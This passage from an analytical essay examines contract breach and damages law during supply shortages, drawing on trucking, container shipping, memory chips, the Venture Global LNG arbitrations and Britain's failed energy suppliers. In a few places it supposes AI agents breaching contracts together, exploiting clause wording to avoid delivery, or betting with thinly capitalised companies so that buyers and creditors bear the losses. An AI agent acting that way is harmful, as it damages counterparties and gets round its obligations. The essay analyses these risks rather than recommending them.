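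If that is right, a spot-market truck is an imperfect substitute for the contracted one. A shipper that received only the difference between the spot and contract rates would be compensated for the higher price but not for the less reliable service. The size of the premium is uncertain because Harris and Nguyen inferred it from which carriers shippers chose and which loads carriers accepted, rather than measuring the benefits directly.

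In their model, linking contract rates to a spot index removes most of carriers' temptation to leave their contracts, and raises the benefits of relationships by 11 percent in a soft market and 28 percent in a tight one. But fewer loads and trucks then reach the spot market, which makes searching there more expensive for everyone else. The two effects cancel out in the soft market and leave a net gain of about 6 cents a mile in the tight one.

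### Container lines and the space they had promised

Ocean carriers make firmer promises than trucking companies. Under an American law of 1984, an importer can sign a private service contract with a shipping line, which typically commits the importer to a minimum number of containers and the line to carrying them at an agreed rate. During the pandemic, demand for imported goods surged, ports became congested and containers ran short. The Federal Maritime Commission's *Definition of Unreasonable Refusal to Deal or Negotiate* (2024) gives the average rate for a 20-foot container in each direction:

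| January | Shanghai to US West Coast | US West Coast to Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1,740 | $730 |
| 2021 | $4,270 | $800 |
| 2022 | $8,130 | $1,220 |
| 2023 | $1,591 | $978 |
| 2024 | $2,845 | $633 |

Several importers complained to the Commission, which regulates shipping lines serving the United States, that carriers had sold the promised space to customers paying spot rates. MCS Industries, a Pennsylvania company that sells home furnishings, alleged that the Chinese line COSCO had carried only 1.6 percent of the containers it had promised to take, and that the Mediterranean Shipping Company (MSC) had carried 35 percent. The shopping channel QVC alleged that another line, Ocean Network Express, had provided 47.75 percent of what it had promised.

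These percentages come from the complainants, so they do not measure how common the practice was. An importer that received all its contracted space had no reason to complain, and no industry-wide figure for shortfalls seems to exist.

The lines had an explanation other than profit: ships were waiting outside crowded ports and empty containers were in the wrong places, so nobody could have carried everything the contracts promised. Carriers told the Commission that customers cancelled bookings too, sometimes on the day of sailing. The Commission accepted that congestion and equipment shortages had restricted importers' access to ships, but it also listed the carriers' own commercial decisions as a cause.

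In the cases themselves, the shipping lines mainly argued that these were ordinary contract disputes that belonged in court, where clauses limiting their liability might have been enforced, and that an importer should have to prove its loss container by container. The Commission rejected both arguments. It held that the importers were claiming under the shipping statute, so a contract clause could not take away their right to full compensation.

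The Commission awarded MCS the difference between its contract rates and the higher rates it had paid for replacement space, a measure much like the American rule on cover. MSC lost by default after repeatedly failing to hand over documents, so the ruling does not establish that it diverted containers to the spot market. MSC had argued that Swiss law might prevent it from producing the documents. The Commission upheld the default in January 2024 and issued its final order that July, about three years after MCS complained.

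OJ Commerce, an online furniture seller in Florida, won $17.6 million from the German line Hamburg Süd in August 2024. The Commission found that the line had unreasonably refused to deal with OJ Commerce and retaliated after the seller threatened to file a complaint. The award was based on estimated lost profit per container, and the statute allows the Commission to award up to double the loss for some violations. The award is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary breach would cost a carrier.

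Hamburg Süd's customer could have bought space on the spot market, but the Commission held that this did not make up for the refusal of a contract. It called the two "qualitatively different products", because a contract guarantees space and a rate for months ahead. A furniture seller that has to bid for every container cannot easily set its prices for the season or promise delivery dates. Harris and Nguyen's estimates for trucking also suggest that the spot market is an imperfect substitute for a contract, although they measured the value of a relationship with a particular carrier, while the Commission was concerned with certainty about space and rates.

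As with any fixed-price contract, full damages should have removed the incentive to sell promised space to someone else. A carrier that had promised space for one container for a year at the January 2021 rate of $4,270, then sold that space for $8,130 in January 2022, would have gained $3,860 and owed the importer the same amount. A line that diverted space for profit must therefore have expected to pay less. It could reasonably have hoped that most customers would avoid a dispute with a company they still needed, that the liability clauses would be enforced, or that any payment would be years away.

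Other importers' goods filled the space that carriers took from importers with contracts, much as had happened with the trucks. American exporters had a different problem, which the table of rates helps to explain. In January 2019 the rate for a container from Shanghai was about 2.4 times the rate for the return trip, and by January 2022 it was almost seven times as high. A line could make more by hurrying the container back to Asia than by waiting for it to be loaded with American goods. On trade between Asia and the United States, lines carried 39 loaded export containers for every 100 loaded import containers in 2019, but only 28 in 2022.

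The Commission concluded that carriers' operating decisions best explained the fall in American exports. Those decisions depended on where equipment was and how much carriers could earn in each direction. Carriers could have made most of these decisions without breaching a contract. But the capacity that exporters lost did not go to other exporters, so substitutes became scarcer for exporters as a group. The ships and containers were serving different customers, much like the gas cargoes that went to Europe instead of Pakistan.

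In 2022 Congress made it unlawful for a shipping line to refuse cargo space unreasonably. The Federal Maritime Commission's 2024 rule applies this both to lines that withhold space they have already agreed to provide and to lines that refuse to negotiate. Ordinary contract law covers only the first case, so it doesn't reach suppliers who respond to a shortage by waiting for their contracts to run out and then refusing to negotiate new ones.

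### Memory makers that repriced

Memory makers could get the higher price without breaking their contracts. Large buyers of DRAM, the working memory in computers and servers, commonly agree on prices with the makers for a month or a quarter at a time. When the market price jumps, these buyers face the increase at the next negotiation.

Demand for memory chips from new AI data centres exceeded supply in late 2025. In November Reuters reported that Samsung had raised some contract prices for server memory by up to 60 percent since September. The price of one 32-gigabyte module rose from $149 to $239. Samsung had also delayed its usual announcement of contract prices for October. In December Reuters reported that the large technology companies were asking Micron, an American maker, for as much memory as it could deliver, at any price. DRAM makers' inventories had fallen to between two and four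 weeks' supply, from 13 to 17 weeks a year earlier.

These reports describe chipmakers raising prices and rationing output. They do not show chipmakers refusing on a large scale to deliver chips already sold at a fixed price, and there seems to be no reliable first-hand account of mass breach. The memory shortage is therefore weak evidence about how suppliers treat binding contracts, but it shows how little protection a short contract gives. A computer maker whose agreed price has expired has no claim to damages if the new price is 60 percent higher, or if the supplier has nothing left to sell it.

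Such a buyer also has few alternatives. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, and a new factory takes years to build. The buyer cannot wait for the promised chips to become available again, as a shipper can with a truck, because they have gone into someone else's servers.

Substitutes cost more for truck shippers and importers, were scarcer for American exporters, and may have been unavailable to some memory buyers without the largest customers' purchasing power. In each case, a surge in demand had created the shortage before suppliers began to leave or reprice their contracts. None of these markets is an example of breaches alone exhausting the supply of substitutes. That would probably happen only if breaching suppliers stopped producing, as in the example of 100 sellers and 20 spare units, instead of selling to somebody else.

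## What the law awards when no substitute can be bought

A buyer that cannot replace undelivered goods can still claim damages. The amount depends largely on which price a court compares with the contract price. When a market has just run out of goods, there may be several prices the court could use, or none.

In the earlier example, 100 sellers abandoned contracts to sell at $10 a unit after their costs rose to $16. Twenty of their buyers paid $20 for the only spare units, which outside suppliers had first offered at $13. The other 80 went without, and each lost $10, the difference between the $20 a unit was worth to them and the contract price.

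### Which market price counts

The 20 buyers who covered are in the best position, because their damages are based on the price they paid. Under the official comment on section 2-712 of the Uniform Commercial Code, it does not matter if a cheaper purchase turns out to have been possible. These buyers should recover the full $10 even if the price drops back to $13 a week later.

The other 80 buyers have to rely on section 2-713, which bases damages on the market price when they learned of the breach. Agents running the same model may send their cancellations within minutes of each other, while the quoted price is still $13. If a court takes that quote as the market price, each of the 80 buyers receives $3 and bears the remaining $7 of the loss, or $560 across the group.

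Sellers that did the same thing would then owe different sums. A seller owes $10 if its customer won one of the spare units and $3 if its customer found nothing. Even an agent that foresaw all of this would expect to owe only $4.40 in damages (0.2 × $10 + 0.8 × $3). It would lose $6 by performing, so it would still breach.

A court need not accept the first quote. Under the drafters' official comments, which appear in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, damages are based on the price in the market where the buyer would have obtained cover, and most of these buyers could never have bought at $13. In *Cosden Oil v. Karl O. Helm* (1984), a seller had cancelled orders for plastic in a rising market. A federal appeals court used the price at a commercially reasonable time after the buyer heard of the cancellation, which gives a buyer time to look for a substitute. If that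 price is $20, all 80 buyers recover their $10, and a seller that expects this will perform.

English courts, by contrast, normally use the market price on the day the goods should have arrived, under section 51 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*. If a seller cancels a July delivery in April, they use the July price. The buyer gains from this rule if the shortage gets worse before July and loses if it has ended by then.

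Section 51 applies this formula only where there is an "available market". Lee's *The Nature and Parameters of the “Market Substitute” Rule* describes this as a market in which the victim can obtain substitute performance. The 80 buyers could argue that no such market existed. If the court agreed, it would apply the general rule in the same section, which awards the loss that directly and naturally results from the breach. That could yield the full $10, but the buyers would have to prove that loss.

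Section 2-723 of the American Code covers cases where the market price is missing. A court can use the price at a reasonable time before or after the proper date, or the price in another place, with an allowance for transport. The official comments also let it consider individual spot sales and expert opinion on the goods' value. None of these is reliable in a severe shortage. A price from the week before the shock is too low, and a price at a distant port is for goods that no ship could have brought in time. When Pakistan's tender for ten gas cargoes drew no bids, a court would have had to choose between an old offer and prices paid by buyers in other countries.

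### Lost profits

If damages based on a low market price don't cover a buyer's loss, the buyer can also claim consequential losses, chiefly the profit it would have made with the goods. Section 2-715 of the Code sets two main conditions. When the parties made the contract, the seller must have had reason to know of the needs that led to the loss. The buyer must also have been unable to prevent the loss by covering or in some other reasonable way.

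A shortage makes the second condition easy to meet, and the official comments also recommend a liberal approach to consequential damages when goods are scarce. The first condition comes from *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier was late delivering a broken mill shaft to an engineer who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The mill stood idle in the meantime, but the carrier did not owe the lost profits because it had no reason to know that the mill could not run without the shaft.

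Suppose the buyer in the example would have spent $6 turning the unit into a product that sells for $26. To recover the missing $7, the buyer must prove that the seller had reason to know of this plan, that a customer would have paid $26, and that the other costs would have been $6. An established manufacturer with an order book can probably do this, while a new company with no sales history may fail. Agents that negotiate in writing leave a complete record, which could make it easier to prove what the seller knew.

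Lost profits can be harder to recover when two suppliers breach at once. Suppose a pump factory needs motors from one supplier and valves from another, and both suppliers' agents cancel in the same week. The motor supplier can argue that the missing valves would have stopped production anyway, and the valve supplier can argue the same about the motors. If a court accepted both arguments, the factory would recover its lost profit from neither. Courts in accident cases generally refuse to let two wrongdoers escape liability this way, but it is less clear how they would divide lost profits between two suppliers with separate contracts.

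### What a liability cap does

Many commercial contracts exclude lost profits or put a ceiling on total damages. The Code permits this, subject mainly to a test of unconscionability that one company can seldom use against another. In the example, a cap of $5 a unit produces the middle row of this table:

| What the court awards | Buyer receives | Loss left with the buyer | Seller's gain from breaching |
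|---|---|---|---|
| Market price taken as $13 | $3 | $7 | $3 |
| Full loss, with a $5 cap | $5 | $5 | $1 |
| Market price taken as $20, or full lost profit | $10 | $0 | −$4 |

The last column is the $6 loss the seller avoids, minus the damages. Once the cap applies, the size of the buyer's loss no longer affects this figure.

Parties probably choose a cap with ordinary price movements in mind. If one seller breaches and its customer covers at $13, the loss is $3 and the $5 cap makes no difference. If all 100 sellers breach, the cap halves what each buyer can recover, including the 20 who covered, who must bear $5 of the extra $10 they paid.

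Many contracts lift the cap on damages for wilful misconduct, but a deliberate breach does not always qualify. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software supplier had stopped work on a project that had become a bad bargain, and its contract removed the limit on damages for "willful acts". New York's highest court held that the phrase covered truly harmful conduct, not stopping performance out of financial self-interest. Under a clause of this kind, an agent that breaches because breaching is cheaper would keep the benefit of the cap, unless the contract said otherwise.

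### Venture Global's 400 cargoes

A long dispute over LNG shows how caps, contract wording and delay work together. The American exporter Venture Global loaded the first cargo from its first plant, Calcasieu Pass, in March 2022, soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up gas prices. According to Mondaq's *Venture Global v Galp*, the company reportedly sold some 400 cargoes on the spot market over the next three years. It began deliveries to its long-term customers only after declaring the plant commercially operational on 15 April 2025. Seven of those customers took it to arbitration, a private alternative to court.

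Venture Global argued that it did not yet owe the customers any gas. Its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), sets out the conditions for commercial operations: the company must have completed and tested all the facilities, the plant must be able to supply enough LNG to meet its long-term obligations, and the customer must have been notified. Until then, the plant produces "commissioning cargos", which the company may sell at market prices. Venture Global blamed the three-year delay on faulty power equipment. The customers replied that it had put off declaring commercial operations so that it could keep selling at the higher market price.

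The wording gave this defence some support, since the seller controlled the last of the conditions. The seller also had a strong reason to wait, because its long-term customers typically pay a fixed fee plus at least 115 percent of the American benchmark gas price, and so their price hardly changed when European prices soared. An AI agent instructed never to breach could find a similar clause and decide that its duty to deliver had not begun.

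Arbitrators reached different conclusions about what appear to be similar contracts:

| Customer | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shell | Lost in August 2025 |
| BP | Won in October 2025, amount still open |
| Unipec (Sinopec) | Settled in autumn 2025 |
| Repsol | Lost in January 2026 |
| Edison | Settled in March 2026 |
| Galp | Won in October 2026, amount still open |
| Orlen | Decision expected by the end of 2026 |

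After the Shell award, Venture Global's chief executive, Mike Sabel, told Argus Media that the contracts were alike and that the company would probably win the remaining cases. Two months later, BP's tribunal found that the company had failed to declare commercial operations on time and had not acted as a "Reasonable and Prudent Operator" (Smith, 2025, *bp wins arbitration dispute against Venture Global LNG*). Repsol's tribunal found that it had acted as one (Oil & Gas Journal, *Venture Global gets arbitrator's nod in Repsol dispute*). The law firm Bracewell (2026) notes that the contracts all came from standard industry forms, but nobody outside the cases knows whether the terms were identical.

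Shell asked for its defeat to be set aside, arguing that Venture Global had withheld communications about the plant from the arbitrators. In March 2026 a New York judge refused Shell's request because courts owe arbitrators' decisions great deference, as Williams, Stempel and Rashad report in *Un tribunal de New York refuse d'annuler une décision d'arbitrage*. A buyer that loses such an arbitration therefore has little chance of a second hearing.

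At one stage the customers' claims added up to between $6.7 billion and $7.4 billion, while their contracts capped the company's liability at $1.6 billion. If every customer had won in full and every cap had held, they would have recovered between 22 and 24 cents on the dollar. (The National Law Review's *Venture Global Update* treats the $1.6 billion as the cap in BP's contract alone, but Argus Media sets it against the claims of all the customers.)

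The cap on BP's damages no longer seems to apply. In a filing quoted in TipRanks' *Venture Global loses arbitration case to BP*, Venture Global said it did not expect the cap to limit the final award. BP first asked for more than $1 billion. By March 2026 it was claiming at least $3.7 billion, and Reuters' *Venture Global a manqué à ses obligations* reports that the sum could exceed $6 billion before interest and costs. A decision on the amount is due in 2027, according to Zonebourse's *BP réclame au moins 3,7 milliards de dollars à Venture Global* (2026).

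Galp, a Portuguese company, won on a similar point, but Venture Global says a cap of $170 million applies to its claim. Galp's contract is for about 1 million tonnes a year, or roughly 52 trillion British thermal units. The cap therefore comes to about $3.30 per million British thermal units if Galp missed one year of deliveries, and about $1.10 if it missed three. For most of 2022, European gas cost some $20 per million British thermal units more than the long-term price. If the cap holds, diverting Galp's gas will have been very profitable even though the tribunal found a breach.

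Edison, an Italian utility, took part of its compensation in goods. Casey (2026), in *Venture Global and Edison announce Calcasieu Pass arbitration settlement*, reports that Venture Global agreed to send extra cargoes to Europe, starting in May 2026. Edison had just lost its Qatari deliveries, so gas may have been worth more to it than a payment, which would have left it competing with other buyers for supply.

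Venture Global is only one seller, and other customers received the gas it diverted, so the case cannot show what happens when production stops. It does show how hard it is for a seller to predict the damages it must weigh under efficient breach theory. The company owed Shell no damages but may owe BP billions for much the same conduct. It has since signed some contracts with a fixed start date for deliveries, which removes the argument about when the plant was ready.

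### Ordering the seller to deliver

When the buyer cannot buy a substitute, a court can order the seller to hand over the goods. The Maine Legislature's *§2-716. Buyer's right to specific performance or replevin* allows this if the goods are unique or "in other proper circumstances". According to the official comment on the section, reprinted by the Hawaii State Legislature, a buyer's inability to cover is strong evidence of such circumstances. If the seller has already set aside particular goods for the buyer, the buyer can recover them through an older remedy called replevin.

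*Laclede Gas Co. v. Amoco Oil Co.* (1975) applied these ideas to a fuel that was still on sale. Laclede, a Missouri utility, bought propane from Amoco for housing developments that were waiting for a natural gas main. Amoco cancelled the agreement in 1973. The trial judge sided with Amoco because the contract gave only Laclede a right to cancel. The federal appeals court reversed and ordered Amoco to keep supplying. Laclede could buy some propane elsewhere, but an expert had testified that it probably could not find another long-term supplier because energy supplies were so uncertain. The court reasoned that Laclede could not replace the assurance of supply over many years. The Federal Maritime Commission later drew a similar distinction between contracted and spot space on ships.

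In *Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum* (1974), VIP had a ten-year contract to supply petrol to Sky's filling stations. In November 1973, during the oil crisis, VIP ended the contract, accusing Sky of exceeding its credit limit. Sky had almost no chance of finding another supplier and was likely to go out of business. An English judge granted an injunction stopping VIP from withholding petrol before the trial. The English statute provides for specific performance only of "specific or ascertained" goods, and petrol that VIP had not yet set aside for Sky was neither. The judge accepted that damages are normally enough for goods that are not specific or ascertained, but held that they were not enough here.

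More recent examples concern goods that are hard to buy elsewhere, though not rare. The *Sales and Leases Outline* bases an illustration on *Sherwin Alumina v. AluChem* (2007), in which a federal court in Texas ordered a manufacturer to keep supplying a type of alumina that only a few companies made.

A liability cap can even help a buyer that seeks a court order to perform. In *AB v CD* (2014), England's Court of Appeal held that a clause limiting damages could make them an inadequate remedy and so support an injunction. In the 100-seller example, a seller whose damages are capped at $5 would pay that amount rather than deliver. If a court orders delivery, the seller would pay at most $6 for a release, but the buyer would want at least $10, so the seller makes the unit. This is the better outcome, since the unit costs $16 and is worth $20. If it were worth only $14, the buyer would accept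 anything above $4, so the two would probably settle and the seller would not make a unit that costs more than it is worth.

But judges also refuse such orders. In *Tower City Grain Co. v. Richman* (1975), an elevator company wanted 10,000 bushels of wheat that a farming family had promised to sell it. According to LexPlug's summary, North Dakota's supreme court ruled that a buyer of interchangeable goods must clearly show that damages would be inadequate, and the company had not shown this. Cover usually works for wheat, so the decision is consistent with *Laclede*.

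An English decision from the same year, *Société des Industries Métallurgiques v Bronx Engineering*, is more worrying for a stranded buyer. A Tunisian company sought an injunction to stop a manufacturer from selling a large machine to someone else. A replacement would have taken nine to twelve months to arrive. The Court of Appeal refused the injunction because the machine was an ordinary product that other firms could make, and money could compensate for the delay. On that reasoning, a court may refuse to grant an order to a buyer whose substitute is merely late.

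These courts came closest to facing a mass breach in 1973, when the price of American cotton rose sharply between planting and harvest and many farmers tried to get out of their advance sales. In *Bolin Farms v. American Cotton Shippers Association* (1974), a federal court held a group of growers to contracts at 29 to 41 cents a pound, although the market price had risen to around 80 cents. Another federal court, in *Mitchell-Huntley Cotton v. Waldrep* (1974), ordered growers to deliver because cotton was scarce. Unlike those farmers, who had a crop to deliver, the 100 sellers have made nothing.

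### When the seller has an excuse

A seller may argue that the shock released it from the contract. If a court agrees, there is no breach and the buyer gets no damages. Section 2-615 of the Code excuses a seller when an event has made performance "impracticable" and both sides had assumed, when they signed, that the event would not happen.

According to the official comment, neither a higher cost nor a rising market excuses a seller on its own. A severe shortage may excuse the seller if its cause is something like a war, an embargo or the unforeseen closure of a major source of supply. In 1975 a federal court in Pennsylvania said it knew of no case in which a cost increase of less than 100 percent had excused a seller. If a unit in the example used to cost $9, a rise to $16 is an increase of about 78 percent, so the sellers would probably not be excused.

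Courts have applied the rule strictly after famous shocks. According to Mondaq, British and American courts refused to release parties that had to use a longer route after the Suez Canal closed in 1956. In 1978 a federal judge rejected Westinghouse's argument that the rise in uranium prices excused it from performing. The law review article *Commercial Impracticability* (1986) argues that judges have paid too little attention to evidence that Karl Llewellyn, the section's main drafter, intended a broader excuse.

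Simultaneous breach could make the excuse easier to use further along the supply chain. A manufacturer has a weak case for being excused if its component supplier has raised its price. If most of the component makers have stopped production in the same month, the manufacturer can describe that as the unforeseen closure of a major source. The end customer might then have no claim against the manufacturer and no contract with the component makers that caused the shortage. A court would first ask whether the manufacturer had taken proper steps to secure its supplies. Once the danger is well known, buying from ten suppliers whose agents all run the same model might no longer count as a proper step.

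Damages also depend on whether the contract would have been performed without the breach. In *Bunge v Nidera* (2015), a seller of Russian wheat cancelled too early after Russia announced an export ban. The buyer claimed about $3 million, the difference between the contract and market prices. The UK Supreme Court awarded it $5, because the ban would have ended the contract anyway and the buyer had lost nothing of value. In a mass breach that follows an embargo, buyers could likewise win on liability and receive almost nothing.

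### Rationing among customers

When an event destroys only part of a seller's capacity, section 2-615 excuses only part of the contract. The seller must divide what it has among its customers in a "fair and reasonable" way, and may include regular customers who have no current contract as well as its own manufacturing needs. If a seller had promised one unit to each of 100 buyers and could make only 20, equal shares would give each buyer a fifth of a unit, which is workable for fuel or grain but not for a machine.

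The seller cannot use rationing to divert goods to higher-priced sales. In *Roth Steel v. Sharon Steel* (1983), a federal appeals court rejected a steelmaker's rationing scheme, partly because the scheme sent steel to a subsidiary that resold it at premium prices.

Under section 2-616, printed in Justia's *2023 Hawaii Revised Statutes* (2023), a buyer offered a ration can agree in writing to take it or end the contract for the deliveries concerned. If the shortfall substantially impairs the value of the whole contract, the buyer can end the whole contract. A buyer that fails to agree within a reasonable time, and at most 30 days, loses its right to those deliveries. That deadline is generous for one notice but less so for a company that receives notices from 40 suppliers in one week, because it cannot sensibly accept a ration of motors until it knows how many valves it will get.

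The duty to ration applies only within one seller's business. No rule of sales law divides the outside suppliers' 20 spare units among the 100 buyers left without goods, so the units go to the highest bidders. The section also does not apply to a seller that fails to deliver because it prefers a higher price. That seller breaches its contract with each customer it does not supply, and the first customer to obtain a court order may take goods that others needed just as badly.

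### Whether courts could act in time

A single buyer with a strong case can get help quickly. On 8 March 1974 Gulf Oil told Eastern Air Lines to accept a higher price for jet fuel or lose its supply within 15 days. Eastern sued, and by 20 March an injunction required Gulf to keep delivering at the contract price. The order came sooner because both companies had agreed to it. The judge issued the final ruling for Eastern in October 1975. Some contracts send disputes to arbitration. The rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, which handled the Venture Global cases, provide for an emergency arbitrator who normally decides within 15 days of receiving the file.

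Such interim orders are hard to get. The buyer usually has to show that it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, and a fall in profit is rarely enough. Sky Petroleum succeeded because it was likely to go out of business without the order. A federal court in America normally asks the buyer to post security in case the order turns out to be wrong, and an English court asks it to promise to cover the seller's losses. A company that has just lost its main supply may struggle to do either.

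If each emergency application takes half a day, 100 of them would occupy one judge for 50 working days. They would be manageable if spread over many courts, but different judges could reach different decisions on the same facts, as the LNG arbitrators did. American federal courts can also combine the early stages of related lawsuits. They combined the electricity companies' claims against Westinghouse, but a ruling on excuse still took three years. Those companies all had the same defendant, whereas the 100 buyers each have a different one, possibly with its own arbitration clause.

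Most of the buyers would therefore end up claiming damages afterwards. BP began its arbitration in 2023 and expects to learn the amount in 2027, and Galp may have to wait until 2028. A large oil company can finance such a wait more easily than a small manufacturer.

An order to deliver helps the 100 buyers only if it arrives while the sellers can still make the goods. An agent can cancel its orders for materials and give up its production slot within a minute of sending the notice of breach, but even a fast court or arbitrator is likely to need a week or two to order delivery.

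## How unpaid damages spread default along a chain of contracts

A buyer that cannot get its goods in time is left with a claim for damages, which is worth only what the seller can pay. Many buyers are also sellers who have promised the missing goods, or something made from them, to their own customers. If they collect too little in damages, they may be unable to pay the damages they owe, and their customers may then fail too, a chain of failures called a default cascade.

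### One chain of three companies

Suppose a manufacturer has agreed to buy a unit from its supplier at $10 and to resell it at $12, leaving aside its own costs. The supplier breaches when the spot price is $20, so it owes the manufacturer $10. The manufacturer now has nothing to deliver and owes its customer $8. If the supplier pays in full, the manufacturer still makes its $2 profit.

If the supplier can pay only half, the manufacturer receives $5. With $2 of its own capital, it has $7 to pay a debt of $8, so it fails, and the customer gets $7. The supplier's missing $5 has cost the manufacturer $4 (its profit and its capital) and the customer $1.

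If the supplier pays half the damages it owes, the manufacturer can pay its customer in full as long as the spot price is no higher than $18. At $13, the price in the earlier example before 100 sellers breached, the manufacturer would owe only $1 and could pay that even if the supplier paid nothing. Simultaneous breaches that drive the price to $20 can therefore bankrupt a company that would easily have survived a single breach.

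The manufacturer is in the same position if the supplier is solvent but the supply contract caps damages at $5 and the resale contract has no cap. Delay can be as harmful. A manufacturer that must pay its customer this year but will wait three or four years for an arbitration award has to find a lender willing to accept the award as security.

### A model of who can pay whom

In a simple chain, the calculation starts with the supplier and works downwards. But companies often owe each other money in loops, so what each can pay depends on what the others pay. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to calculate all the payments together. Researchers mostly use their model to study banks, but it applies to any group of companies with debts to one another.

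The model needs two sets of figures: what each company owes every other, and how much cash each has from outside the group. No company pays more than it has, owners get nothing until creditors have received everything due to them, and a company that falls short pays each creditor the same fraction. The payment by company *i* is then:

*pᵢ = min(dᵢ, cᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼᵢ pⱼ)*

Here *dᵢ* is company *i*'s total debt, *cᵢ* is its outside cash, and *sⱼᵢ* is the share of company *j*'s debts owed to company *i*. A company pays everything it owes or everything it has, whichever is less.

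Eisenberg and Noe proved that at least one set of payments always satisfies this rule for every company at once, and that under mild conditions there is only one. An exception is two companies with no cash that each owe the other $5, since the rule is satisfied if both pay in full or if both pay nothing. *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) explains that the natural choice in such cases is the solution with the largest payments, because it leaves every company as well off as possible.

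*Optimal Monitoring and Mitigation of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2014) describes a way to find the solution in rounds. The first round assumes that everyone pays in full. The manufacturer would then have $12 to pay its $8 debt, but the supplier has only $5 to pay $10, so it defaults. The second round reduces the supplier's payment to $5, which leaves the manufacturer with $7, so it defaults too. Nobody else defaults in the third round, and the calculation ends with payments of $5 and $7. Companies that default in the first round would have failed even if everyone had paid them, while those that default later fail because others did not pay them. Since every round but the last adds at least one default, the method never needs more rounds than there are companies.

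Correlated breaches use up the capital that would otherwise stop a cascade. Suppose the manufacturer buys ten units from ten suppliers and has $20 of capital, so its position per unit is unchanged. If all ten suppliers perform, it makes $20 and ends with $40. Each supplier that breaches and pays half costs it $5, so it survives eight breaches but not nine. If each supplier has a 5 percent chance of breaching and they decide independently, the chance of nine or more breaches is about two in 100 billion. If they all decide alike, the manufacturer fails one time in 20. (Holding the spot price at $20 in both cases understates the difference, because one or two breaches would hardly move the price.)

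The companies further down the chain are weaker too. A customer that loses $1 on one contract can probably absorb the loss. If it buys from ten manufacturers and all ten have lost their suppliers, it loses $10 when it most needs money to buy replacements.

The model leaves out factors that would make a cascade worse. It moves losses between companies without adding to them, whereas a real insolvency also loses money to legal fees and rushed sales. If those cost $2 in the example, the customer would receive $5 instead of $7. The model also treats debts as fixed, although damages rise with the spot price. It requires a full list of debts, which *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) calls a strong assumption even for banks. A manufacturer usually knows its suppliers but may know little about the companies that supply them.

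### Companies with little to lose

A seller that could not pay damages has less reason to avoid owing them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses this for accidents. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. In the model, people with very few assets take no care to prevent accidents, and those with more assets take more care. People with few assets also engage in too many risky activities. The problem is less severe when the law holds people liable only if they were careless, since they can then avoid liability by taking care. Contract damages generally do not depend on carelessness, so sellers are closer to the more severe case.

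For a seller, the risky activity is promising goods it has not secured. Suppose a trading company with $10,000 promises to deliver 10,000 units at $10 and has bought none of them. The spot price is equally likely to fall to $8, which would earn the company $20,000, or rise to $13, which would cost $30,000. The bet loses $5,000 on average. But if the price rises, the company can lose only its $10,000 and its customers bear the other $20,000, so the bet gains the owners $5,000 on average.

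Having few assets can also make a seller more likely to breach. In the example of the 100 sellers, performing costs a seller $6 a unit and full damages are $10. A seller with $12 of assets per unit has $6 left if it performs and $2 if it breaches and pays, so it performs. A seller with $4 cannot pay for production and ends up with nothing whether it tries to perform or breaches and pays what it can. Its owners do better by breaching and withdrawing the $4 before a court rules, although creditors can sometimes reclaim such withdrawals.

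An AI agent has no assets of its own, so the limit is what its owner can lose. Software makes it cheap to run a trading company without staff, and an owner could put each agent in a separate company with very little money. An agent told to maximise that company's profit would have good reason to take bets like the one above. If many such companies used the same model and price forecast, they might all take the same bet and fail in the same week.

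Nobody seems to have tested this by varying a company's assets and measuring how often its agent breaches. The closest evidence comes from the catering experiment, in which the agents owed no damages.

Unlike Shavell's accident victims, buyers choose whom they deal with, so the problem should be milder for contracts. A buyer can check a seller's accounts, ask for a guarantee from its parent company, or go elsewhere. This protects buyers only if they consider more than price. A purchasing agent that always accepts the lowest bid would tend to pick sellers that leave the cost of failure to others.

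### The British energy suppliers

British households had little reason to check their energy supplier's finances, because the regulator, Ofgem, had a scheme to keep them supplied and protect their credit balances if the supplier failed. Suppliers bought gas and electricity wholesale and sold them at fixed or capped prices. A supplier that had not fixed its own costs in advance was making the same bet as the trading company. Between February and December 2021, the average wholesale price of gas rose from £16 to £92 per megawatt hour.

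The National Audit Office reviewed administrators' reports on 24 of the 29 failed suppliers, and 17 of them mentioned insufficient hedging, meaning too few contracts fixing the price of future purchases. Oxera, a consultancy, studied a sample of suppliers for Ofgem and found that all the failed ones had debts greater than their assets. Most had also relied heavily on customers' advance payments to fund their business. Ofgem had set what it called a "low bar" for new entrants, and the National Audit Office concluded that shareholders effectively had nothing to lose by leaving the market. This fits Shavell's theory, although Ofgem's data were too limited to show how many suppliers had deliberately bet on low prices.

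Ofgem's estimate of the cost in May 2022, which excludes the largest supplier, Bulb, breaks down as follows:

| Cost of the failures | £ million |
|---|---|
| Wholesale energy above what customers could be charged | 1,993 |
| Customers' credit balances | 217 |
| Finance for the suppliers that took over | 127 |
| Extra operating costs | 44 |
| Missed payments to renewable energy schemes | 296 |
| Total (with rounding) | 2,678 |

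When the failed suppliers missed their renewables payments, the loss passed down a chain much like the one in the example. The rules required solvent suppliers to cover the gap, and those suppliers added it to their customers' bills.

The suppliers that took on the stranded customers faced a larger risk, because they had to buy energy at the new wholesale price and could not charge more than Ofgem's price cap. A levy on all household bills would repay them, but repayment normally started about 15 months after they took over. Ofgem shortened the wait so that some could receive money from May 2022. Without the levy, or with the usual delay, some of these suppliers might have failed too.

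Spread over all households, the cost was about £94 each. If only the 2.4 million transferred customers had paid, it would have been about £1,100 each. Ofgem also considered raising the price cap far enough to save other suppliers at risk, but calculated in November 2021 that this would cost consumers more than letting those suppliers fail and sharing the cost.

A failed supplier's hedges had become valuable because they fixed a low price, but that value went to its creditors, and any remainder to its shareholders, rather than to the new supplier. The new supplier bought energy at the current price and recovered the extra cost through the levy.

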